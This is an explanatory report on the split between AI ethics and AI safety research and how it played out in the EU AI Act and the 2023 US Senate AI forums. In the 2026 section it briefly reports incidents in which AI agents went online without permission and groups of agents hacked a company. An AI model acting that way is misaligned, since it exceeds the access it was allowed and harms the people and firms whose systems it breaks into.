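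Because AI companies gain from talk of extinction, some ethics researchers wanted safety researchers to admit this before they would consider working together. Not every company saw the benefit, given that Meta stayed out. The gain also doesn't show whether the danger is real, since a true warning can be good for business.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

By the summer of 2023 the charge had spread beyond the "Stochastic Parrots" authors. The editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a response to that editorial, notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

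In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through a paid survey platform, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

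Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

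Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. If the charge is right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

Headlines about AI causing extinction mostly did not distract people from its immediate harms. They raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the smaller increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

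One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about extinction gave a rating 0.11 points higher, which was indistinguishable from no effect. The third experiment did not include British participants, so it wasn't an exact repeat, but Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

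This weakens the claim that frightening stories crowd out ordinary people's other worries. It is much weaker evidence against the version that matters most to AI ethics researchers, which is about institutions. A person filling in a survey can give every harm a high score, but a foundation has to divide a budget, a newspaper has limited space, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Participants in the experiments didn't have to make such choices for an institution. They also answered straight after reading a handful of headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of coverage do. Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, as she told the University of Zurich.

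The complaint about resources predates the letter. Bristow and colleagues report that many ethics researchers see the safety side as better organised and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in government, though some safety researchers dispute that this imbalance exists. Testing for an imbalance would require a record of who received money and official attention over time.

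Campaigners have since also argued that extinction warnings don't mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. They say concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, and their advice is partly a view about tactics. But it fits the Zurich ratings, and it gives AI safety groups a selfish reason to care about present harms, because they may not win over many voters without addressing them.

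### Who writes papers with whom

Other researchers have tried to measure the division. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at how often people from the two fields write papers together.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 keywords typical of AI safety, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to check whether each match was on the subject. That left 6,442 papers. They classified papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers, and only 609 mixed papers. They sorted authors in the same way and studied the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers.

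They report that 83.1 percent of co-author links connect people in the same category. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and found that a small group of very well-connected people, the top 5 percent of authors, appears on 88.1 percent of them. The abstract says that 5 percent of papers account for over 85 percent of the connections, but the detailed results are about people.

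That second number is weak evidence of a gap between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 percent of authors still carried 86.4 percent of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few academics who write with a great many others, and very little comes from the border between the two fields. Their figure for distance is better evidence. Only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random.

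Even the 83.1 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison. People mostly write papers with others who study the same thing, and Roytburg and Miller didn't check whether, say, translation and computer vision researchers work together any more often. Their classification also puts 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the mixed category, which makes it hard to describe the two fields as completely separate communities. It doesn't prove that half the researchers work across the divide, though, because a single keyword from the other field's list is enough to put someone in that category.

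Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they left out journals, company reports and preprints, that different definitions of the two fields could change the numbers, and that people can read and learn from each other's work without writing together. They believe the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of 3,550 papers. For AI ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier survey and from the output of 35 organisations and various individuals, up to July 2025. One author then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies.

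Ethics papers dealt mostly with discrimination and exclusion, while safety papers dealt mostly with systems that pursue the wrong goal or fail in unfamiliar conditions. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven concerns that appear in both fields. The table gives the angle each field tends to take.

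| Shared concern | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | Explanations that people can use to challenge a decision | Understanding a model's inner workings in order to control it |
| Wrong assumptions about what a system should do | Misunderstandings between people and machines, bias that appears in use | Design errors and poorly understood capabilities |
| Unreliable tests | Whether outcomes are fair | Whether a model is weak, open to misuse or uncontrollable |
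| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright, illegal or abusive content | What a model memorises and can do as a result |
| Conditions that change after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, attempts to bypass safeguards | Attacks on models and attempts to bypass safeguards |

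This gives some hope for joint policies. If a law made companies reveal what data they trained on, both fields could use the information. The table also shows why shared vocabulary isn't enough. Two researchers can both demand "interpretability" when one means a letter explaining why a bank refused someone a loan, and the other means a tool for detecting deception inside a neural network. A law that required only the tool would not give the loan applicant an explanation.

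Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of AI ethics and AI safety papers has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers in their wording. They warn that some of this may come from academics using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

They describe four ways of handling the dispute:

- Radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side.
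- Disengagement, in which they refuse to discuss the differences and get on with technical work.
- Compartmentalized coexistence, in which they share conferences and acknowledge each other politely but pursue separate agendas.
- Critical bridging, in which they set out where they disagree and still look for problems to work on together.

The exchange of March 2023 was mostly confrontation, though the ethics researchers' reply was more specific about common ground than its tone suggests. The institute's answer that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges" sounds like coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, but they admit that confrontation may be useful where compromise would weaken a demand or let a company pose as responsible. They also admit that they set aside goals that may be incompatible, which people drafting a law would have to face.

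Both studies measure papers rather than the wider movements, so neither would include the pause letter or the reply to it. Unions, parents' groups and churches hardly figure in this research, and neither study looks at lobbying or money, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say may be the main cause of the hostility. Sorting by venue also misplaces people. One of the papers the institute cited in its letter, on AI as a potential existential risk factor, appeared at an ethics conference, so it falls in the ethics half of the 3,550.

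### Whether there are two camps at all

Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is false and harmful. They describe how each side stereotypes the other. Ethics people supposedly care only about social harms, see every problem as social, and dismiss AI progress as hype, while safety people supposedly care only about extinction, see every problem as technical, and follow longtermist philosophy. Bristow and colleagues also argue that the labels mislead, because "near-term" harms like discrimination will last for decades and "long-term" ones may arrive within ten years. They add that someone arrested because of a faulty face match would call that a safety problem.

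They mainly argue that people disagree about many separate questions, and that their answers don't divide them into two camps. People differ over whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether open models are dangerous, whether a global race is under way, and whether concentrated corporate power threatens democracy. Someone may fear rogue AI and also believe that AI companies exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules. The left and the right each include people who take loss of control seriously and people who don't. Some groups, including security professionals, open-source developers and people outside rich countries, fit neither camp's stereotype. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone made a similar point about the words "near-term" and "long-term".

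Bristow and colleagues accept that the disagreement is real. They think its root is a difference over how likely AI is to escape control, which affects how urgent every other issue looks. They also see a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to give priority to the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to those who are worst off now. More civil debate won't remove either difference. But Bristow and colleagues list many points that most people in both groups accept, including that companies don't take responsibility seriously enough and that governments need to regulate.

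The two studies of papers can't settle whether the camps exist, because both started by sorting the papers into safety and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they assumed a binary because it was practical. The large mixed group in Roytburg and Miller's data fits Bristow and colleagues' argument better than Roytburg and Miller's headline figure does.

Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments assign different risks to different teams, that opponents design tests of contested claims together, and that people publicly acknowledge when the other side is right. They cite open letters that people on both sides had already supported, such as one asking for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models. They report that some critics reject the idea of bridging the divide altogether, but believe these critics are a minority. The atmosphere was tense enough that they withheld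 some of their references and didn't name the people who had commented on drafts.

### Relations in 2026

The quarrel hasn't ended. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes it as strongly evident on social media, at conferences and in public bets between researchers, and considers money only part of the explanation. But more scholars are trying to map the gap and close it, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). They have a professional body for the purpose, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in the association's conference proceedings, pointed out that its call for papers still put safety and ethics into separate tracks.

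Outside universities, the AI debate is no longer mainly between ethics and safety. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes several factions, including accelerationists who want as little regulation as possible, a nationalist "tech right" focused on beating China, and right-wing populists who distrust the companies. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports that accelerationists accuse people who warn of catastrophe of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Ethics researchers made a similar complaint in 2023, but they wanted regulation aimed at the companies' present conduct, while accelerationists want hardly any regulation.

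The line between present and hypothetical harm has also moved. NPR reports that in the two months before late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents had gone online without permission. It also reports that groups of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, the firm where Mitchell worked when she criticised the letter. These incidents make it harder to call loss of control imaginary. The question of responsibility that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors raised still applies, because companies built and ran the agents.

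Some people who were on different sides in 2023 have since endorsed the same declaration. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that Bengio and Russell endorsed it in March 2026, as did Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. The Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate the declaration.

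## The European Union, where a shared vocabulary came before the AI Act

European Union officials did roughly what advocates of talking first recommend. In 2018 they brought companies, academics and campaigners together to describe what good AI would look like, and they published the result in 2019. The EU then proposed the AI Act in 2021 and adopted it in 2024. The Act kept most of the vocabulary, but people still disagree about what it requires, and in 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties that gave the words legal force.

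### The expert group

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. In its call for members, the Commission planned for up to 30 seats and said it would not have to act on anything the group produced. About 500 people and organisations applied, and the Commission appointed 52, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. They included people from Google, IBM and BMW, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has funded much AI safety research. The group had two tasks, to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

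Business had the largest share of seats in all three counts. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies and three from lobbying associations, half of the 52. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, an article from the news site EUobserver, gives 26 business members out of 56, alongside 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. Some members left and the Commission replaced them, which may explain part of the difference. The European Commission (2022) put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies.

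Counting employers may understate the companies' influence, since EUobserver also reported that many experts who advised the EU had funding ties to large technology firms. Klöver and Fanta found only four specialists in ethics and no academic expert on data protection.

The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the seven requirements that an AI system should meet to count as "trustworthy":

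1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being
7. Accountability

Companies could follow the guidelines or ignore them. In July 2020 the group added a checklist that developers could use to assess themselves.

### Red lines and "ethics washing"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the few ethicists in the group. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and came up with several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are.

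Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and describes "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to the two journalists. Bonefeld-Dahl told EUobserver that the group was "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group".

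The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, such as AI becoming so intelligent that it escapes human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if the section stayed, so industry wasn't mainly responsible this time. Metzinger thought such scenarios very unlikely but didn't want to ignore them. The mathematician Olle Häggström had helped him with some of the unused writing and, in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), shared his disappointment. A footnote records that some members took these risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic. The same disagreement resurfaced four years later with the pause letter.

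Metzinger called the practice "ethics washing", which Times Higher Education quotes him defining as to "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated". In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "deliberately vague" and the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

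One reply, from the blogger greentfrapp (2019) in *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, is that the guidelines do treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, although they don't list them all. On the conceptual point, Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces the objection to a premise about trust that philosophers had defended for decades, so a reader who uses "trustworthy" to mean "reliable and lawfully run" can mostly avoid it. Metzinger himself, in the article that criticized the guidelines, called them the best in the world on the subject, and he told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German university magazine, that the basic European idea was exactly right.

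The evidence for deliberate delay is mixed. In November 2018 the group stopped discussing legislation because it feared missing the deadline for the ethics guidelines. Klöver and Fanta noted that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the Commission proposed a binding law only two years after the guidelines came out. Any companies that hoped ethics would replace law were disappointed, though they did help choose the words that lawmakers started from.

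### What the words became

The Commission set out its plans in a White Paper in February 2020. Metzinger and another member of the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The formal proposal came on 21 April 2021 and sorted AI into four levels of risk. A few uses would be illegal, "high-risk" uses such as hiring software would carry most of the duties, some systems would have to disclose that they were AI, and the rest would face almost no new rules.

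EU officials based the proposal on product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts and puts duties on the companies that make, import or sell them. The 2019 guidelines had concerned everyone an AI system affects, so the proposal used the same words for a different group of people.

The clearest case is human oversight. The experts had paired it with "agency", and wanted AI to empower people and let them make informed decisions. Oversight has its own article among the high-risk duties, but agency does not. Under Article 14, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it, and stop it. Two competent people must confirm any match by a system that identifies people from their bodies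 or faces, with exceptions for police, border control and asylum. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal*, a 2022 article about the first draft, criticises the draft for giving little emphasis to the overseers' own responsibilities. The final law requires organisations to ensure that their overseers are competent.

Transparency changed more. The experts had wanted the data, the system and even the business model to be transparent, with explanations suited to whoever needed them. Under Article 13, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a company must be transparent to "deployers", the organisations that use the system. It must give them instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. So if a bank buys software to assess loans, Article 13 protects the bank, while the applicant has to rely on other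 parts of the Act.

As part of accountability, the experts had said that people harmed by AI should have accessible redress, but the 2021 proposal gave individuals no rights. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a right to complain to a regulator (Article 85) and a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86).

| Word | In the 2019 guidelines | In the AI Act |
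|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Part of respecting people's ability to decide for themselves | A design duty for high-risk systems, so that operators can monitor and stop them |
| Transparency | Openness about data, systems and business models, with explanations for those concerned | Instructions for the organisation that uses a high-risk system, plus a duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
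| Accountability | Audits and redress | Duties on companies, with narrower rights to complain and to get an explanation |
| Environmental well-being | AI should be sustainable | Mostly voluntary codes, plus energy records for general-purpose models |
| Trustworthy | The overall aim | Part of the Act's stated purpose, with no duty of its own |

According to Recital 7 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the rules for high-risk AI should take the guidelines into account. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the law.

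Some of the deleted red lines also came back. The Act bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. The red line on autonomous weapons did not return, because the Act doesn't cover military AI. Metzinger wrote in 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines. He was partly right, and the return of some red lines is the best argument that a weak agreement on words need not prevent a stronger law.

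### What nobody had discussed

The expert group did not write about general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything, and the Commission's first draft did not regulate them as such. A law based on risk levels classifies systems by their purpose, and a model that can write a poem or screen a job application has no single purpose.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the negotiations were well under way. Parliament and the member states then had to write rules for general-purpose AI models without an agreed vocabulary for them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding duties on model makers. The compromise became Chapter V of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation,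 have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

This is awkward for anyone who wants agreement before legislation. The Commission spent years developing a careful vocabulary, and within four years of its publication lawmakers' most urgent question was one the vocabulary didn't cover. But the long-term risks that the group had reduced to a footnote would have been a useful starting point.

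### Civil society organises around a draft

Groups like BEUC and the research organisation AlgorithmWatch had seats in the expert group, but industry outnumbered them. They formed their own joint position after the Commission published its proposal. On 30 November 2021 a coalition led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, published a statement on the Act. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*, which reproduces the statement, gives the number of organisations as 115, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives 119 besides EDRi itself.

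Ten organisations wrote the text, among them AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, the criminal justice group Fair Trials, the migrants' rights network PICUM and the consumer group ANEC. An early copy on the Belgian Disability Forum's website has almost the same opening, with a blank for the number of signatories. Most signatories therefore probably joined when the text was nearly finished, like those who signed the pause letter. Unlike the pause letter, however, this text had drafters from several fields who had to agree among themselves.

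They agreed in unusual depth. The statement has nine goals and many amendments to particular articles, including one to delete the phrase "over a certain period of time" from the proposed ban on social scoring. Of the five depths of agreement, these groups had reached shared legal text. The Commission had made that easier by giving them a draft to amend.

None of the nine goals concerns general-purpose models or loss of control. In the statement, "future-proof" means that regulators should be able to add new uses to the lists of banned and risky systems.

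The groups got part of what they wanted:

| Demand in 2021 | Outcome in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Anyone using a high-risk system must first assess its effect on fundamental rights | Applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems |
| Extend the ban on social scoring to private companies | Adopted |
| Ban emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, with exceptions |
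| Ban remote facial recognition in public places by anyone, live or from recordings | Covers live use by police, with exceptions |
| Ban AI that predicts crimes | Covers predictions about a person that rest only on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban AI that profiles migrants in ways that restrict asylum rights | Not adopted, though many migration uses count as high-risk |
| A right to an explanation and a way to complain | Both adopted, in narrower form |
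| Public reporting of the energy use of all AI | Not adopted |

Article 27 of the AI Act now requires the impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, users must describe who could be harmed and what they will do about it, then send the result to a regulator. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* treats this as a minimum that national authorities may exceed.

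It's hard to say how much of this the coalition caused, because members of the European Parliament had their own reasons to want many of the same changes. The groups kept campaigning, and Amnesty International's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* reproduces another joint statement they issued as the final closed negotiations between the EU institutions began. But they couldn't change the law's structure, and its four risk levels stayed. The 2021 statement had called the risk-based approach "dysfunctional" in its existing form, because the danger of a system also depends on where someone uses it. People who organise around a draft can correct its articles, but by then someone else has decided what kind of law it is.

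### The code of practice

Lawmakers left the detailed duties for general-purpose models to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, ran the drafting from September 2024 and invited comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including model makers, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired the work and wrote the text. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction. The chairs published three drafts and released the final code in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

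The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the safety chapter, signatories promise always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The 2019 experts had kept loss of control out of their main text. Discrimination is not among the four. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more discretion to decide whether those risks count as systemic.

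Civil society had less influence on the code than on the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model makers got meetings with the chairs that other participants did not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code is voluntary, but the duties it covers have been legally binding since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them since 2 August 2026.

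### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk duties, which cover most of what the 2019 experts had written about, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to delay them. Parliament adopted the part on AI on 16 June 2026 and the member states adopted it on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

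Systems for uses such as hiring, credit and policing now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The delay covers Articles 13, 14 and 27. But National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. The existing bans stayed in force, the duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes began on time, and from 2 December 2026 the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. So in December 2026 the parts of the Act closest to Metzinger's red lines apply, but most of the duties that grew out of "human oversight" do not.

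The delay also has a lasting effect. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate rule. A firm that starts selling hiring software in 2027 may therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years.

The official reasons were that the technical standards companies need were late, and that some member states were slow to set up their regulators. The 2021 coalition had warned that the Commission was planning for too few staff in national authorities. It had also objected that private standards bodies "largely dominated by industry actors" would settle political questions, such as how much bias to tolerate, but it had not predicted that their work would be late. Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer in Munich, said in TechTarget's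 *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) that the text "is very broad and defines the outcomes", while the standards should tell companies how to comply. Stix and Maas feared agreements that stop at vague principles. The EU went further by making the principles binding, but the law kept some of their vagueness.

The amendments also changed the meaning of some words. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The Commission wanted to remove that duty, but lawmakers kept the term and now require only measures to support AI literacy, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes. The same law lets more companies process sensitive data, such as data about race or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. That may improve fairness, the fifth requirement of 2019, while somewhat weakening privacy, the third.

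### Do they read the words alike?

The shared vocabulary is still in use. The Parliamentary Ombudsman of Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026) presents even the postponement as a step towards "responsible and trustworthy AI". But people judge the same changes by different standards. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, called the Commission's plan "deregulate to accelerate" in an interview with Euronews (2025). He wants transparency for the applicant who is refused a loan because of a biased model and doesn't know that a model was involved. The pressing problem for Splittgerber's clients is that nobody has told them precisely what to do.

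In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a response to the amendments, legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's high-risk rules are excessive and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing them. Finance Watch dislikes the result for the opposite reason, and neither dispute is about definitions.

The next negotiations are over the standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the people who write them will largely decide how much oversight counts as "effective" and how much transparency is "sufficient". In June 2026 the Commission appointed a 174-member Advisory Forum from academia, civil society and industry to advise on putting the Act into practice, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The forum is more than three times the size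 of the group that wrote the guidelines.

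## The US Congress: the Senate forums of 2023 and the moratorium vote of 2025

The European Commission's expert group took ten months to agree on a vocabulary. In the United States, Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who led the Senate in 2023, wanted to go faster. He planned to bring AI companies and their critics together behind closed doors for a few months, find out what they agreed on, and have senators turn it into law. The meetings led to a list of suggestions and very little legislation. In 2025 campaigners won an almost unanimous Senate vote on AI, but it only removed a clause from a bill. They then spent more than a year arguing over what Congress should pass instead.

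### Schumer's plan

Schumer worked with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich. The radio station WFDD reported that when the four met in May 2023, Schumer was already circulating an outline. Under it, independent experts would test AI products before companies released them, and users would see the results. Schumer hoped to repeat the success of the CHIPS and Science Act, which both parties had backed the year before. But that law mainly gives money to chip makers and researchers, and few firms lobby against subsidies, so it wasn't a close model.

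Schumer's June speech launching the project, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, doesn't include the testing plan. He instead offered five principles: innovation (which he called the "north star"), security, accountability, protection for the country's democratic foundations, and explainability. He chose them after talking to more than 100 people, so the forums would start from principles that their guests hadn't negotiated with one another.

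Schumer wanted the guests at the forums to "debate the major challenges, and forge consensus about the way to go." He argued that ordinary hearings couldn't do this because each senator gets five minutes to ask about a different subject, and AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. Committees would still write the bills. He warned that success was not guaranteed, but said even partial consensus on some of the problems would be worth having.

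### Who came

Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, recorded nine forums:

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | The workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as banking and health | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
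| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

That adds up to 165, as Fortune (2023) also reports. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Her civil society figure includes think tanks as different as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation. Unions had 13 of the first 127 places, and the last two forums each added one union representative.

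On these numbers industry had a smaller share than it had in the European expert group, but the forums varied widely in who attended. About 60 percent of the guests at the opening session were well-known figures from technology companies, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and more than 65 senators came. At the session on extreme risks, Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts. The 21 guests at the national security forum included two civil liberties groups and one union, and the rest came mostly from technology and defence.

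Both sides of the 2023 dispute over the pause letter took part in the forums, though usually on different days. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the session on innovation, and Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the institute's letter, attended the one on high-impact uses a week later. The two sides were more mixed on 6 December, when the AI safety researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell met with Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research group that studies the social effects of technology.

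Schumer opened that session by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a probability of doom. Russell objected that the danger shouldn't be forecast like the weather, because it depends on what people decide to do. He also noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Okezue Bell, president of the civil society group Fidutam, told Miller that many of the guests thought dealing with near-term harms would help prevent long-term ones. Stix and Maas had hoped for this kind of reasoning when they urged the two camps to cooperate.

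### What they agreed on

At the opening session, Schumer asked who thought the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. After the second forum, he told the Senate that "government has to be involved on AI" and that everyone at both forums had agreed on this, according to Senate Democrats' *Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*.

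The investor Marc Andreessen attended that day, a week after publishing a manifesto that seemed to compare AI regulation to murder. He may still have agreed with Schumer that the government should be involved, since the industry guests talked mostly about public money for research, and funding research is a form of involvement. Both a supporter of licensing and an opponent of almost all regulation could accept that principle, which made it nearly useless to anyone drafting a bill.

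The guests came closer to agreement on some subjects. At the session on privacy and liability, most of them thought that an AI law had to include privacy rules and that whoever is best placed to prevent a harm should be liable for it. They disagreed about whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, should cover text that an AI system generates.

The copyright session produced a more precise disagreement because four senators had already drafted a bill, the NO FAKES Act, which would let people control digital copies of their voice and appearance. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, while the film studios' association wanted stronger free speech protections first and was working with the senators' staff on the wording. The two sides could bargain over the text, as the European coalition did after 2021, without having to agree about the nature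 of AI.

The format left little time for discussion at other sessions. Sixteen people shared two hours at the session on high-impact uses, and Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, said she never got another chance to talk about discrimination by banks. When Miller asked Mitchell what else she would have liked to discuss, she answered "EVERYTHING". The organisers also kept the press out, and senators couldn't ask questions at the opening session. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed meetings for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

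Meeting in private may have made participants more candid, or at least more polite. Senator Young said he had expected much more disagreement about the role of government. But it is easier to agree when nobody has to commit to anything. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who attended the second forum, thought the important part would come "when they start putting pen to paper".

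### The roadmap and the shadow report

After the last forums, Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but wouldn't name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Schumer had promised legislation within months.

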